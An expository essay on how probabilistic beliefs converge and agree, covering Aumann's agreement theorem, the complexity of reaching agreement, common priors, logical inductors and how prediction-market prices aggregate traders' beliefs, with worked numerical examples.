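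The Beta example shows that forecasts of the next trial can converge even without this condition. If the true rate is exactly 70%, neither Beta prior meets the condition, because each gives probability zero to any single rate. The forecasts for the next trial still approach 70%, as the formula shows, but both people will always give probability zero to the long-run rate being exactly 70%. The two priors give probability zero to the same events, so they are absolutely continuous with respect to each other and, by the theorem, each person is certain that their forecasts will merge.

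A reasoner meets the condition if her prior gives the true distribution any positive weight, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) rely on this condition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for a theory of agents that predict one another's behaviour. They point out that the forecasts converge even if the future does not resemble the past. But the condition is hard to meet when the environment contains other learners, because each agent's prior must then give some weight to a world in which the others are forming beliefs about that agent.

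Gaifman and Snir (1982) proved theorems of this kind for sentences. Their reasoners give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and are uncertain only about empirical facts. Any two possible worlds must differ on something the reasoners will eventually observe. As a reasoner observes more, its probability for each sentence then approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the reasoner gives probability zero. The opinions of two reasoners merge if both reasoners give probability zero to the same sentences.

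Domination lets us apply the Blackwell-Dubins theorem to the limit prices of two logical inductors, P and Q. Suppose a computable process generates the bits, possibly at random, like a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The universal semimeasure gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under that process, and so do both sets of limit prices. The process is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to both limit distributions. If we condition both on the same growing string of data, their forecasts merge with probability 1, however different they were at first.

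When every bit is a zero, we can bound the number of errors. Suppose P's limit prices give a 1% probability to all the bits being zeros. Each time the conditional forecast gives the next bit at least a 10% chance of being a 1, the probability of the string so far shrinks by at least a tenth. That probability can't fall below 1%, and 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 1%, so this can happen at most 43 times.

Theorems are the only evidence about independent sentences of arithmetic. Every completion of the theory contains every theorem, so theorems cannot distinguish one completion from another. If P's limit price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is 99.9 cents and Q's is 0.1 cents, conditioning both on every theorem of Peano arithmetic leaves the two prices unchanged.

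## Agreement through exchanging opinions under a common prior

Opinions can also converge through conversation. If Alice puts the chance of rain at 80%, Bob can work out what she might have seen and revise his own estimate without seeing her evidence. Aumann (1976) proved the basic theorem about this kind of learning in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither knows what the other has seen.

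### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that only she knows. The fact becomes common knowledge once one of them says it aloud to the others.

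An announcement like this can be informative even if everyone already knew the fact. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Suppose two diners are messy. Both already knew that someone was messy, and neither wipes her face at the first ring. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own, so both wipe their faces at the second ring.

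Aumann's model starts from a set of possible states of the world. Suppose there are nine, numbered 1 to 9 and all equally likely. Alice learns only which of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state, and Bob learns only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. If the true state is 1, Alice knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A person knows an event if the event includes every state in her cell.

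We can find what is common knowledge in state 1 by following a chain of possibilities. Alice thinks the state may be 3. In state 3, Bob would think it may be 4. In state 4, Alice would think it may be 6, and the chain continues through 8 to 9. An event is common knowledge only if it includes every state that such a chain can reach, which here are all nine.

To prove the theorem, let C be the set of states that the chains can reach. C is a union of Alice's cells and also a union of Bob's cells. If it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for some event is 40%, she gives the event 40% in each of her cells in C. The probability of the event given C is a weighted average of her probabilities in those cells, so it is also 40%. If it is common knowledge that Bob's probability is *r*, the same argument shows that the probability given C is *r*. Both calculations use the same prior, so *r*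 is 40%.

Two people with a common prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in which Alice's cells are *ab* and *cd* and Bob's are *abc* and *d*. The event is {*a*, *d*} and the true state is *a*, so Alice gives the event probability 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Bob knows Alice's probability because it is 1/2 in both her cells. Alice knows Bob's because it is 1/3 in both *a* and *b*. But Bob thinks the state may be *c*, in which case Alice could not tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. His probability is therefore not common knowledge, so they can continue to disagree.

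The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- **A common prior.** Before receiving any private information, both people had the same probability for every state.
- **Bayesian updating.** Each person's current probability is the prior conditional on her cell.
- **Logical omniscience.** A logical truth holds in every state, so both people give it probability 1.
- **Known cells.** Each person knows what the other would know in every state, and this is itself common knowledge.

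Aumann argues that the last assumption does not limit the theorem, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learns in it. Samet later extended the theorem to people who may not know that they don't know something, so their information need not divide the states into non-overlapping cells.

Logical omniscience is a more restrictive assumption. *Uncommon Knowledge*, a dissertation on epistemic logic and game theory, examines how Aumann's theorem uses the assumption that all tautologies are common knowledge. Because of this assumption, the model cannot describe two people disagreeing about a digit of π that neither has calculated.

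### Reaching agreement by turns

Aumann's theorem describes people whose probabilities are already common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how two people can make their probabilities common knowledge by taking turns announcing them, each revising after hearing the other. With finitely many states, the two people always end in agreement.

In the nine-state example, let the event be {3, 4} and the true state 1. Alice speaks first.

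| Speaker | Probability | States still possible for someone who hears only the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 1 to 6, because in 789 she would have said 0 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 1 to 4, because in 5 or 6 he would have said 0 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 1 to 3, because in 4 she would now be certain and say 1 |
| Bob | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

Alice says 1/3 both times, but Bob learns from her second statement that the state is not 4, which he had thought possible. If the state had been 4, Alice would have learned this from Bob's statement and changed her estimate.

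*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a version in which both people announce their opinions simultaneously. They announce 1/3 and 1/2 twice before agreeing. In general, the process takes fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two people's information partitions, which is six here.

With enough cells, two rational people can repeat the same pair of different opinions *n* times, for any number *n*, and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall this result from their earlier work and prove that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. The only restriction is that if one person claims certainty, the other must agree at once.

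For example, two people may both say 25% twice before both switch to 75%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis build such conversations backwards. Suppose an event is true with probability 1/4, false for one reason with probability 1/12, and false for another reason with probability 2/3. Alice can tell whether the second reason applies, and Bob has no private information. If the second reason does not apply, Bob says 25%, Alice says 75% and Bob agrees. To add an earlier 25%, we add states in which Bob would be certain of the answer, in proportions that make Alice say 25% whatever she has seen. Bob learns nothing from her opening statement, and she learns from his 25% only that he is not certain. We can lengthen the conversation by adding more states in the same way.

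Two people can therefore keep repeating the same number even though their opinions haven't settled. Their opinions settle only once neither can infer anything more from the other's statements.

### Agreement without the best answer

Alice and Bob could instead tell each other everything they know. In the nine-state example, Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Their combined information leaves states 1, 2 and 3, so their answer would be 1/3, the same one they agreed on by exchanging opinions.

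The two answers can also differ. A review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Both say 1/6, whatever they rolled. Their probabilities are equal and common knowledge from the start, so exchanging them changes nothing. But if they told each other their rolls, they would know for certain whether the results match.

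This failure depends on an exact tie. The review gives the six faces slightly different chances, such as 16.4% for one and 17.0% for another. Alice's probability of a match then equals the chance of the face she rolled, so Bob can infer her roll and knows whether they match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such failures are rare in a precise sense. But people round their numbers, and if Alice says "about a sixth", Bob can't tell whether she means 16.4% or 17.0%.

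Conversation can also change opinions that already agree. In the review's other example, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The coin is tossed twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen independently at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both say that the coin favours heads with probability 90%. When Benjamin hears Abigail's 90%, he realises that she saw heads too. She may have seen the same toss, which would tell him nothing new, so he raises his probability only to about 94%, and Abigail does the same. If they told each other which toss they had seen, they would end up at 90% if it was the same one and about 99% if not.

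### How long the conversation must be

If exact agreement required people to tell each other most of what they know, the theorem would have little bearing on real conversations. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected to find this kind of obstacle and found that approximate agreement comes fairly quickly. Suppose two people with a common prior want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, and want their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most

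1/(δε²)

messages, no matter how much each of them knows. To come within 0.25 with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all states, weighted by the prior. When Bob hears Alice's estimate, his new estimate takes account of everything hers revealed. Among the states in which she would say a given number, his new estimates average out to that number. It follows that

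average of (Bob's estimate)² = average of (Alice's estimate)² + average of (difference)².

As long as they differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the last term is more than δε², so each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

We can check this against the nine-state example. Alice's first estimate is 1/3 in six states and 0 in three, so its average square is 2/27. After the next message, Bob's estimate has an average square of 3/27. Alice's next estimate has 4/27, and so does Bob's last, because they now agree in every state.

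Announcing an exact number could take many digits, but Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. Alice and Bob imagine an observer who has the same prior and hears only the conversation. Each says whether their own estimate is well above, well below or close to the observer's. The number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof is 3,072.

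Taking turns can require more messages than necessary. In one of Aaronson's examples, Alice and Bob each hold a string of +1s and −1s, and the quantity they are estimating depends on products of neighbouring entries from the two strings. When Alice's estimate reveals her first entry, Bob can multiply it by one of his own, which she does not know. Her message therefore resolves one disagreement but leaves another of the same size, so they need almost 1/ε² messages. Another procedure needs only two messages, in which each person sends a batch of entries with increasing random noise added to later entries, so that no single unanswered message leaves a large disagreement.

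For N people who pass messages through a network, the bound grows to the order of Nd²/(δε²), where *d* is the largest number of steps between any two of them.

These results limit the number of messages but ignore the computation needed to produce them. Aaronson also considers people with limited computing power, who estimate probabilities by sampling states and add noise to their messages to hide small errors. The amount of computation they need does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within 0.25 with a probability of 75%, that quantity is 262,144, so he doesn't regard the procedure as practical.

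The probability of agreement in all these results is calculated under the common prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, Alice and Bob may have a long conversation when they expected a short one. The theorem also does not guarantee that the estimate they agree on is right. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one question Aaronson's work leaves open is when that estimate is approximately right.

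Suppose Bob says that there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that it is 90%. In Aaronson's model, if Alice is a Bayesian who shares Bob's prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. People seldom expect their opponents to come round so completely, which suggests that they do not think they share a prior, or do not trust each other's reasoning.

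### Why anyone trades

The same reasoning makes betting hard to explain. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose traders have already made every exchange that benefits all of them, such as trades that spread risk, and then receive private information. If they share a prior and how they get their information is common knowledge, they have no reason to trade with one another because of the new information.

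For a simple bet, the argument is close to Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice and Bob both expect to profit. Alice expects a profit in each of her cells in C, so her average profit over C is positive, and the same holds for Bob. But each wins what the other loses, so the two averages must add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

The nine-state example shows how the trade fails. In state 1, Alice thinks a share in the event {3, 4} is worth 33 cents and Bob thinks it is worth 50, so both expect to profit from a sale at 40 cents. Alice offers a share, but Bob learns nothing from this because she would make the same offer in any of her cells. When Bob accepts, Alice learns that he is in the cell 1234. If she were in 456, she would now know that the state is 4 and the share will pay a dollar, and she would withdraw. Instead she confirms the sale. Bob then learns that the state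 is 1, 2 or 3, so the share is worth 33 cents to him and he withdraws.

Since people do trade, at least one of the conditions must usually fail. A farmer who sells her crop in advance wants protection from a fall in price, and she may accept a small expected loss for it. Some traders enjoy gambling or make mistakes, and others can profit by trading with them. Two traders may also have different priors, in which case both can expect to gain even after each has learned everything the other knows.

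People may also fail to draw the inferences that the theorem requires. In his own work on information-processing errors, Geanakoplos points out that it is easy to add up the cost of a basket of goods at current prices but much harder to deduce what the weather around the world must have been to produce those prices. A true Bayesian who does the first must also do the second, but someone who takes prices at face value can add up the cost without deducing the weather, and may keep trading when a Bayesian would stop.

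The theorem does not rule out trade in a logical inductor, because the traders follow fixed rules that need not account for why anyone would take the other side, and the market must accept every order at its listed price.

### The dispute over common priors

Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from John Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was unsure about this and noted that his theorem could count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree about probabilities. But he did not consider that evidence conclusive, because each may think the other makes systematic errors.

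Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson use the assumption to challenge ordinary disagreement. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, which Econlib quotes, describes another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. In Aaronson's account of their case for common priors, if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as different teachers. Before that influence they had the same prior, so their seemingly different priors are one prior conditioned on different experiences. The same argument applies to earlier influences, back to conception. If only genes remain, a person has to ask why she should trust an opinion that she would reject if her genes had been different.

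Hanson made the argument precise in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) by assuming that people also have beliefs about how they got their priors. Suppose a coin toss gave Alice a prior of 80% for some event and Bob one of 20%, and would have given them the reverse if it had landed the other way. If Alice thinks the toss had nothing to do with the event, learning how it landed should not affect her probability. She can consistently keep her 80% only if she believes the toss was more likely to land as it did if the event happens. Bob has to believe the opposite. So they can have different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

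Defenders of differing priors can accept this and reply that beliefs about origins may differ too. Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), examined the arguments for common priors and denied that rationality requires them. Economists let people have different tastes without asking for a reason, and subjective probability theory gives them no more reason to require identical priors than identical tastes. Keynes and Carnap tried and failed to derive a unique prior from logic, which also suggests that rationality does not require a common one.

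Hanson's argument assumes some agreement at an earlier stage and cannot show that people must have it, so it does not settle the dispute. But it makes disagreement harder to defend, because someone who keeps her prior after hearing the other side has to claim that her upbringing or her genes are a better guide to the truth than the other person's. Comparing priors to tastes does not help her, since nobody has to think her taste in food is more accurate than her neighbour's.

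Hanson also asked whether limited computing power could explain disagreement. *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) considers two people who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but cannot do all the calculations. If they agree that their estimates meet certain simple consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about the world only if they also disagree about the size of their average errors. An average error is the same in every state of the world, so private information about the state cannot explain disagreement about that error. He concludes that such disagreements are not fundamentally due to differences in information.

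A common prior is sufficient for Aumann's conclusion but not always necessary. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) proves an agreement theorem for people who have conditional probabilities even given events to which they assign probability zero. In one example with four states, Alice is initially certain that the state is *a* or *b*, and Bob is certain that it is *c* or *d*. But both would give *a* and *b* a probability of 1/2 each if they supposed that the state was one of the two. Because they share these conditional probabilities, they agree that *a* has a probability of 1/2 when the state is *a* or *b*, despite their opposite priors.

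### Agreement with weaker assumptions

Recent work replaces the common prior with conditions that people or programs can test. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor and a machine learning model that predict outcomes for a long series of patients. For each patient, they take turns giving predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then both receive the outcome. Neither needs a prior or a theory of what information the other has.

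Instead, the doctor and the model must both meet a condition called conversation calibration. For example, across all the cases in which the doctor said 50% and the model answered 70% in a given round of the conversation, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, for every round, and for the doctor's answers to the model. Bayesians with a correct prior meet this condition automatically, and a simple algorithm that tracks its past errors can meet it too. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that approximately meets it.

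If both are calibrated in this sense, then over enough cases they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds in all but a fraction δ of them. Aaronson's bound is the same, and a version of his argument explains why. If the doctor says 50% and the model answers 70%, and the model's answer is right on average, then its squared error is lower than the doctor's by an average of 0.04 per case, the square of the difference. Each round in which more than a fraction δ of the conversations continue therefore reduces the average squared error by more than δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds.

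The argument also shows that longer conversations make predictions more accurate, which Aumann's theorem does not imply. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a doctor who names only the treatment she prefers. The conversation then lasts at most 1/(εδ) rounds, where ε measures how much worse each party considers the other's choice.

Calibration does not guarantee that the two parties use all their information. If 30% of patients relapse, a doctor and a model that both predict a 30% chance of relapse for every patient are calibrated and agree immediately, even if combining their information would improve their predictions. A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), extends the approach to combining both parties' information.

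Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, keeps Bayesian agents but lets them start from different priors. He is interested in whether people and AI systems can come to agree on what a task requires, and he points out that even two people are unlikely to have a common prior. For two agents and one task, he proves that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement is at most of the order of

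D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. Exchanging evidence could not achieve this alone, since two agents who know exactly the same things have no more evidence to exchange. Nayebi shows that agents can instead find a common prior with high probability, however far apart they start.

Nayebi's result drops the implausible assumption of a common prior, but it can require an impractical amount of communication. Unlike Aaronson's bound, his grows with the number of states, D, and a task with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion states. Nayebi also still assumes that each agent knows how the other's information divides the states.

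In models of non-Bayesian social learning, each person in a network repeatedly combines her neighbours' current beliefs by a simple rule, without Bayesian reasoning about what they know, and then updates on a private signal. Suppose Alice and Bob give a hypothesis probabilities of 90% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 70%. Taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for the hypothesis and for its negation, then rescaling the two results to add up to 1, gives 75%. The same method with the harmonic mean gives about 79%. If Alice starts from 75% and then sees a signal that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, she moves to about 86%.

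Earlier models usually had everyone keep using the same aggregation rule. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, prove that people can use different rules, and change them over time, and still all become certain of the true hypothesis with probability 1. The result requires conditions on the rules, the network, the signals and the initial beliefs. Information must be able to flow from anyone to anyone else, and each person's set of neighbours must stay fixed.

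The informativeness of the members' signals limits how fast the group can learn under any choice of rules, and a poor choice can make learning much slower. Oukaci and colleagues show that one person with uninformative signals can keep the whole network from learning exponentially fast. People in this model agree because evidence keeps arriving and leads them all to the truth, as when Bayesian opinions merge, whereas Aumann's two people can agree without any new evidence about the world.

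### Comparison with logical inductors

| | Bayesian conversation | Conversation calibration | Social learning | Two logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior | needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| Logical omniscience | needed | not needed | each person must know how likely her signals are under each hypothesis | not needed |
| What the parties receive | each other's opinions | each other's predictions, then the outcome | neighbours' beliefs and private signals | the same list of proofs |
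| What they agree on | any event, approximately | most predictions, approximately | the true hypothesis | decidable sentences, in the limit |
| Limit on time | 1/(δε²) messages | 1/(ε²δ) rounds in most cases | bounds on the rate of learning | none |

The time limits in the table measure different things. Aaronson's bound counts messages between people who already know every logical consequence of what they have heard. His version for limited reasoners still assumes a subroutine that calculates the quantity in any given state. If the quantity is whether a sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, no program can do that for every sentence. A logical inductor has to spend its time on the work that these models take for granted, so its lack of a time limit does not show that it is worse at reaching agreement.

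Logical inductors also agree for a different reason than Bayesians with a common prior, who can settle on a poor estimate once they have nothing left to infer from each other. Two inductors agree on a decidable sentence because each one's price for it approaches the truth, even if neither has access to the other. Before their prices converge, they may differ because of unfinished calculations, a kind of error that Aumann's model excludes.

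Two logical inductors over the same theory do not settle their differences on independent sentences by announcing their prices. Announcements work in Aumann's model because they reveal private information, and these inductors have none. By conditioning on suitable extra axioms, one can construct inductors P and Q whose limit prices for the consistency of Peano arithmetic are far apart, one close to 0 and the other close to 1. A program computes P's price on any given day, so Peano arithmetic already proves what that price is. Giving Q that price may save it some calculation but, like any other theorem, does not change its limit price.

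Hanson's question about origins applies especially to these two inductors. The extra axioms that separate them reflect no evidence about consistency, so someone who knew their origin would have no reason to prefer either price. The logical induction criterion does not require an inductor to consider where its prices came from, so both can keep their limits and still satisfy it.

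## Prediction markets with money: what their prices aggregate

In prediction markets, people bet real money on elections, basketball games and other events. The shares they trade are the same kind that a logical inductor trades, and people often read the prices as probabilities. But traders have limited money, choose how much of it to risk and may wait months to be paid, so prices depend on how they bet as well as on what they believe. The prices of related propositions can also stay inconsistent if no one finds it worthwhile to correct them.

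### Kelly bettors and the weighted average of beliefs

The relation between beliefs and prices is simplest when every trader follows the Kelly criterion, which means choosing the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. With probability 1, a bettor who follows it will grow richer than an otherwise identical bettor who doesn't, over a long enough series of bets. Suppose a Kelly bettor gives an event probability *p*, and a share that pays a dollar if the event happens costs *m* dollars. If *m* is below *p*, she spends the fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her wealth on the share. If *m* is above *p*, she spends the fraction (*m* − *p*)/*m* on the opposite share, which pays a dollar if the event does not happen.

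Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that if all traders bet this way, supply and demand balance at the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth:

*m* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *w*ᵢ is trader *i*'s share of the total wealth and *p*ᵢ is her belief.

For example, suppose Alice thinks an event is 80% likely, Bob thinks it is 40% likely, and each has $100. A share in the event costs 60 cents. Alice spends half her wealth and gets 83⅓ shares for $50. Bob spends a third of his on the opposite share, which costs 40 cents, and gets 83⅓ shares for $33.33. Together they pay $83.33, which is what the winner will collect. The table shows what happens next if they hold the same beliefs about another event of the same kind.

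| | Alice's wealth | Bob's wealth | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first event | $100 | $100 | 60¢ |
| After a "yes" | $133.33 | $66.67 | 66.7¢ |
| After a "no" | $50 | $150 | 50¢ |

After a "yes", Alice owns two thirds of the wealth and Bob one third. A Bayesian who started with equal confidence in their forecasts would arrive at the same weights, because Alice thought a "yes" twice as likely as Bob did. In general, a "yes" multiplies each trader's wealth by *p*ᵢ/*m* and a "no" multiplies it by (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(1 − *m*), which are the factors in Bayes' theorem.

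The price can therefore adjust to past outcomes even if no trader's beliefs change. Beygelzimer and her co-authors simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and had fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. After ten successes in 15 trials, the distribution of wealth across those beliefs was close to Beta(11,6). A Bayesian who started from a Beta(1,1) prior would have that same distribution over the success rate and would put the chance of another success at 11/17, or about 65%.

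There is also a guarantee that does not depend on how the events come about. It measures forecasts by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, Alice's 80% costs her 0.22 and Bob's 40% costs him 0.92. Let *L* be the market's total loss over a series of events and *L*ᵢ the total loss of trader *i*. Then for every trader,

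*L* ≤ *L*ᵢ + ln(1/*w*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is her share of the wealth at the start. The proof takes one line. Her share at the end is *w*ᵢ × e^(*L* − *L*ᵢ), and nobody can own more than all the wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Over 10,000 events, that is less than 0.0005 per event.

This bound resembles the one on traders' gains in Garrabrant and colleagues' program, where a trader's copy can gain less than three dollars divided by its weight in the pool. In both cases, the less weight a good trader has at the start, the longer the price may ignore her. But the Kelly bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*ᵢ. If a trader has a millionth of the wealth, the market's loss exceeds hers by at most 13.8, whereas a copy with a weight of one in a million could gain almost $3 million from the inductor. (Log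 loss and dollars are different units, so only the way the two bounds grow is comparable.)

The Kelly market needs a steady supply of outcomes, because wealth moves between traders only when bets pay out. Its price is an average of the beliefs of the traders present, weighted by wealth, so if all those beliefs are between 30% and 40%, the price will never exceed 40 cents, even if the event happens nine times out of ten. A logical inductor's traders include every efficiently computable strategy, so at least one would buy at 40 cents and profit.

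Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the amount given by the Kelly criterion. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets like a full Kelly bettor with belief λ*p* + (1 − λ)*m*, where *p* is her own belief and *m* is the market price. The price is then an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth times λ. If Alice bets the full amount and Bob a quarter of it, the price in the example rises from 60 to 72 cents, though neither has changed their mind. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled down, and it followed an average that gave more weight to recent events.

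### Manski's objection

The weighted average assumes that traders bet cautiously. In 2006 the economist Charles Manski argued that the price need not equal the mean belief. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) summarise his point as follows: differences in belief, combined with limited budgets, can make it impossible to infer the mean belief from the price.

In a simple version, 100 traders have one dollar each and care only about expected profit. Anyone who thinks the share is underpriced spends her dollar on it, and everyone else spends a dollar on the opposite share. At a price of *m*, each buyer gets 1/*m* shares and each of the others gets 1/(1 − *m*) opposite shares. The numbers of the two shares bought are equal only when the fraction of traders who assign the event a probability above *m* equals *m*.

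Suppose 60 traders believe 62% and 40 believe 5%. The price is 60 cents, because 60% of the traders think the share is worth more than that. But the mean belief of all 100 traders is 39%. A trader who believes 62% stakes everything for an expected gain of two cents a share, so she has as much influence as someone who is certain. If the same people were Kelly bettors, the price would be 39 cents. At 60 cents, those who believe 62% would stake 5% of their wealth, while those who believe 5% would stake 92% of theirs on the other side.

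In this version, the price sets only loose bounds on the traders' mean belief. If the price is 60 cents, then 60% of the traders put the probability at 60% or more, and the others put it anywhere from zero to 60%. The mean belief could be anywhere from 36% (0.6 × 0.6) to 84% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6).

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that traders who dislike risk do not bet like this. Traders whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth are Kelly bettors. If their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals their mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price is usually close to the mean, though sometimes biased, under other plausible attitudes to risk.

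Their reply makes the usual reading of prices reasonable as an approximation, but that reading depends on knowing something about how people bet and who has the money. If one trader has 90% of the wealth, the price mainly reflects her opinion, even if every trader is a perfect Kelly bettor.

### When prices reveal private information

An average of beliefs can also be less informative than the evidence behind them. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 50%, and each privately sees an independent piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each now gives the event a probability of 80%, so a market of Kelly bettors sets the price at 80 cents. But the two pieces of evidence together favour the event by 16 to 1, which supports a probability of 94%. The Kelly bettors in the model miss this because they do not use the price to infer anything about other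 traders' evidence.

Joan Feigenbaum, Lance Fortnow, David Pennock and Rahul Sami studied traders who do draw such inferences. In their model, each trader knows one bit, 0 or 1, and all have the same prior over the bits. They trade a share that pays a dollar if a certain function of all the bits equals 1. In each round, every trader bids what she expects the share to pay, the average bid becomes the price, and everyone learns from it.

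Let the function be a majority vote of three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A trader with a 1 bids 75 cents and a trader with a 0 bids 25 cents. If two traders hold a 1 and the third holds a 0, the average bid is about 58 cents. No other combination produces that price, so everyone now knows that the share will pay, and the next price is one dollar.

Feigenbaum and her co-authors proved that such a market reaches the right answer under every prior if the function is a weighted threshold, meaning that the bits can be given weights so that the function equals 1 exactly when the total weight of the 1s reaches some fixed level. The market then needs at most as many rounds as there are traders. For any other function, the market fails under some prior. One such function equals 1 only when exactly one of two bits is 1. If both bits are fair coin tosses, each trader bids 50 cents whatever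 her bit is, so the bids reveal nothing about the bits and the price stays at 50 cents forever.

A different prior can make the same function easy for the market to compute. If each bit has an independent 60% chance of being 1, the price is 40 cents when both are 1, 60 cents when both are 0, and 50 cents when they differ, so traders can work out the answer from the price.

Traders in this model bid honestly, but a real trader might hide what she knows, or bid misleadingly to profit from other people's mistakes later. Michael Ostrovsky (2012) proved that even when traders plan ahead in this way, the price in every equilibrium converges to the value that their combined information implies, provided that the share is what he calls separable. A share is not separable if, under some prior, all traders would have the same estimate of its value whatever each had seen, even though their combined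 information could show that estimate to be wrong. The share in "exactly one of two bits is 1" is not separable, because this happens under the prior in which the bits are two fair coin flips.

### A market maker that prices joint outcomes

Bets on related propositions often trade separately. At a racetrack, for instance, a bet on a horse to win does not directly affect the odds that it will finish in the top two. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule avoids this by having a program, called an automated market maker, set all the prices together and trade with anyone at any time. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the formulas.

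The operator first lists the possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen. If traders hold *q*ᵢ shares in outcome *i*, its price is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σⱼ e^(*q*ⱼ/*b*),

where the sum includes all outcomes and *b* is a positive number that the operator chooses. With a larger *b*, each purchase moves the price less. To buy shares, a trader pays the resulting increase in

*C* = *b* × ln Σⱼ e^(*q*ⱼ/*b*).

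Two propositions, A and B, have four joint outcomes. If *b* is 100 and nobody has bought anything, a share in each outcome costs 25 cents. A trader then pays $35.74 for 100 shares in "A and B". The market maker prices every other proposition by adding up the prices of the outcomes in which it is true.

| Share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25¢ | 47.5¢ |
| A | 50¢ | 65.0¢ |
| B | 50¢ | 65.0¢ |
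| A or B | 75¢ | 82.5¢ |
| B, if A is true | 50¢ | 73.1¢ |

The new prices are immediately consistent with one another, without an arbitrageur. The price of "A or B" is the price of A plus the price of B minus the price of "A and B", before and after the trade. If the operator knows that A implies B, she leaves out the outcome in which A is true and B is false. The remaining three outcomes start at about 33 cents each, so A costs about 33 cents and B about 67, and no trade can make A more expensive than B.

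A trader who raises an outcome's price from *p* to *p*′ earns *b* × ln(*p*′/*p*) if that outcome happens. In the example, the buyer earns $64.26 if A and B are both true. A trader who will trade only once maximizes her expected profit by moving the prices to her own probabilities. Chen and colleagues add that honest trading is also an equilibrium for people who plan ahead, if their private information is independent given the outcome.

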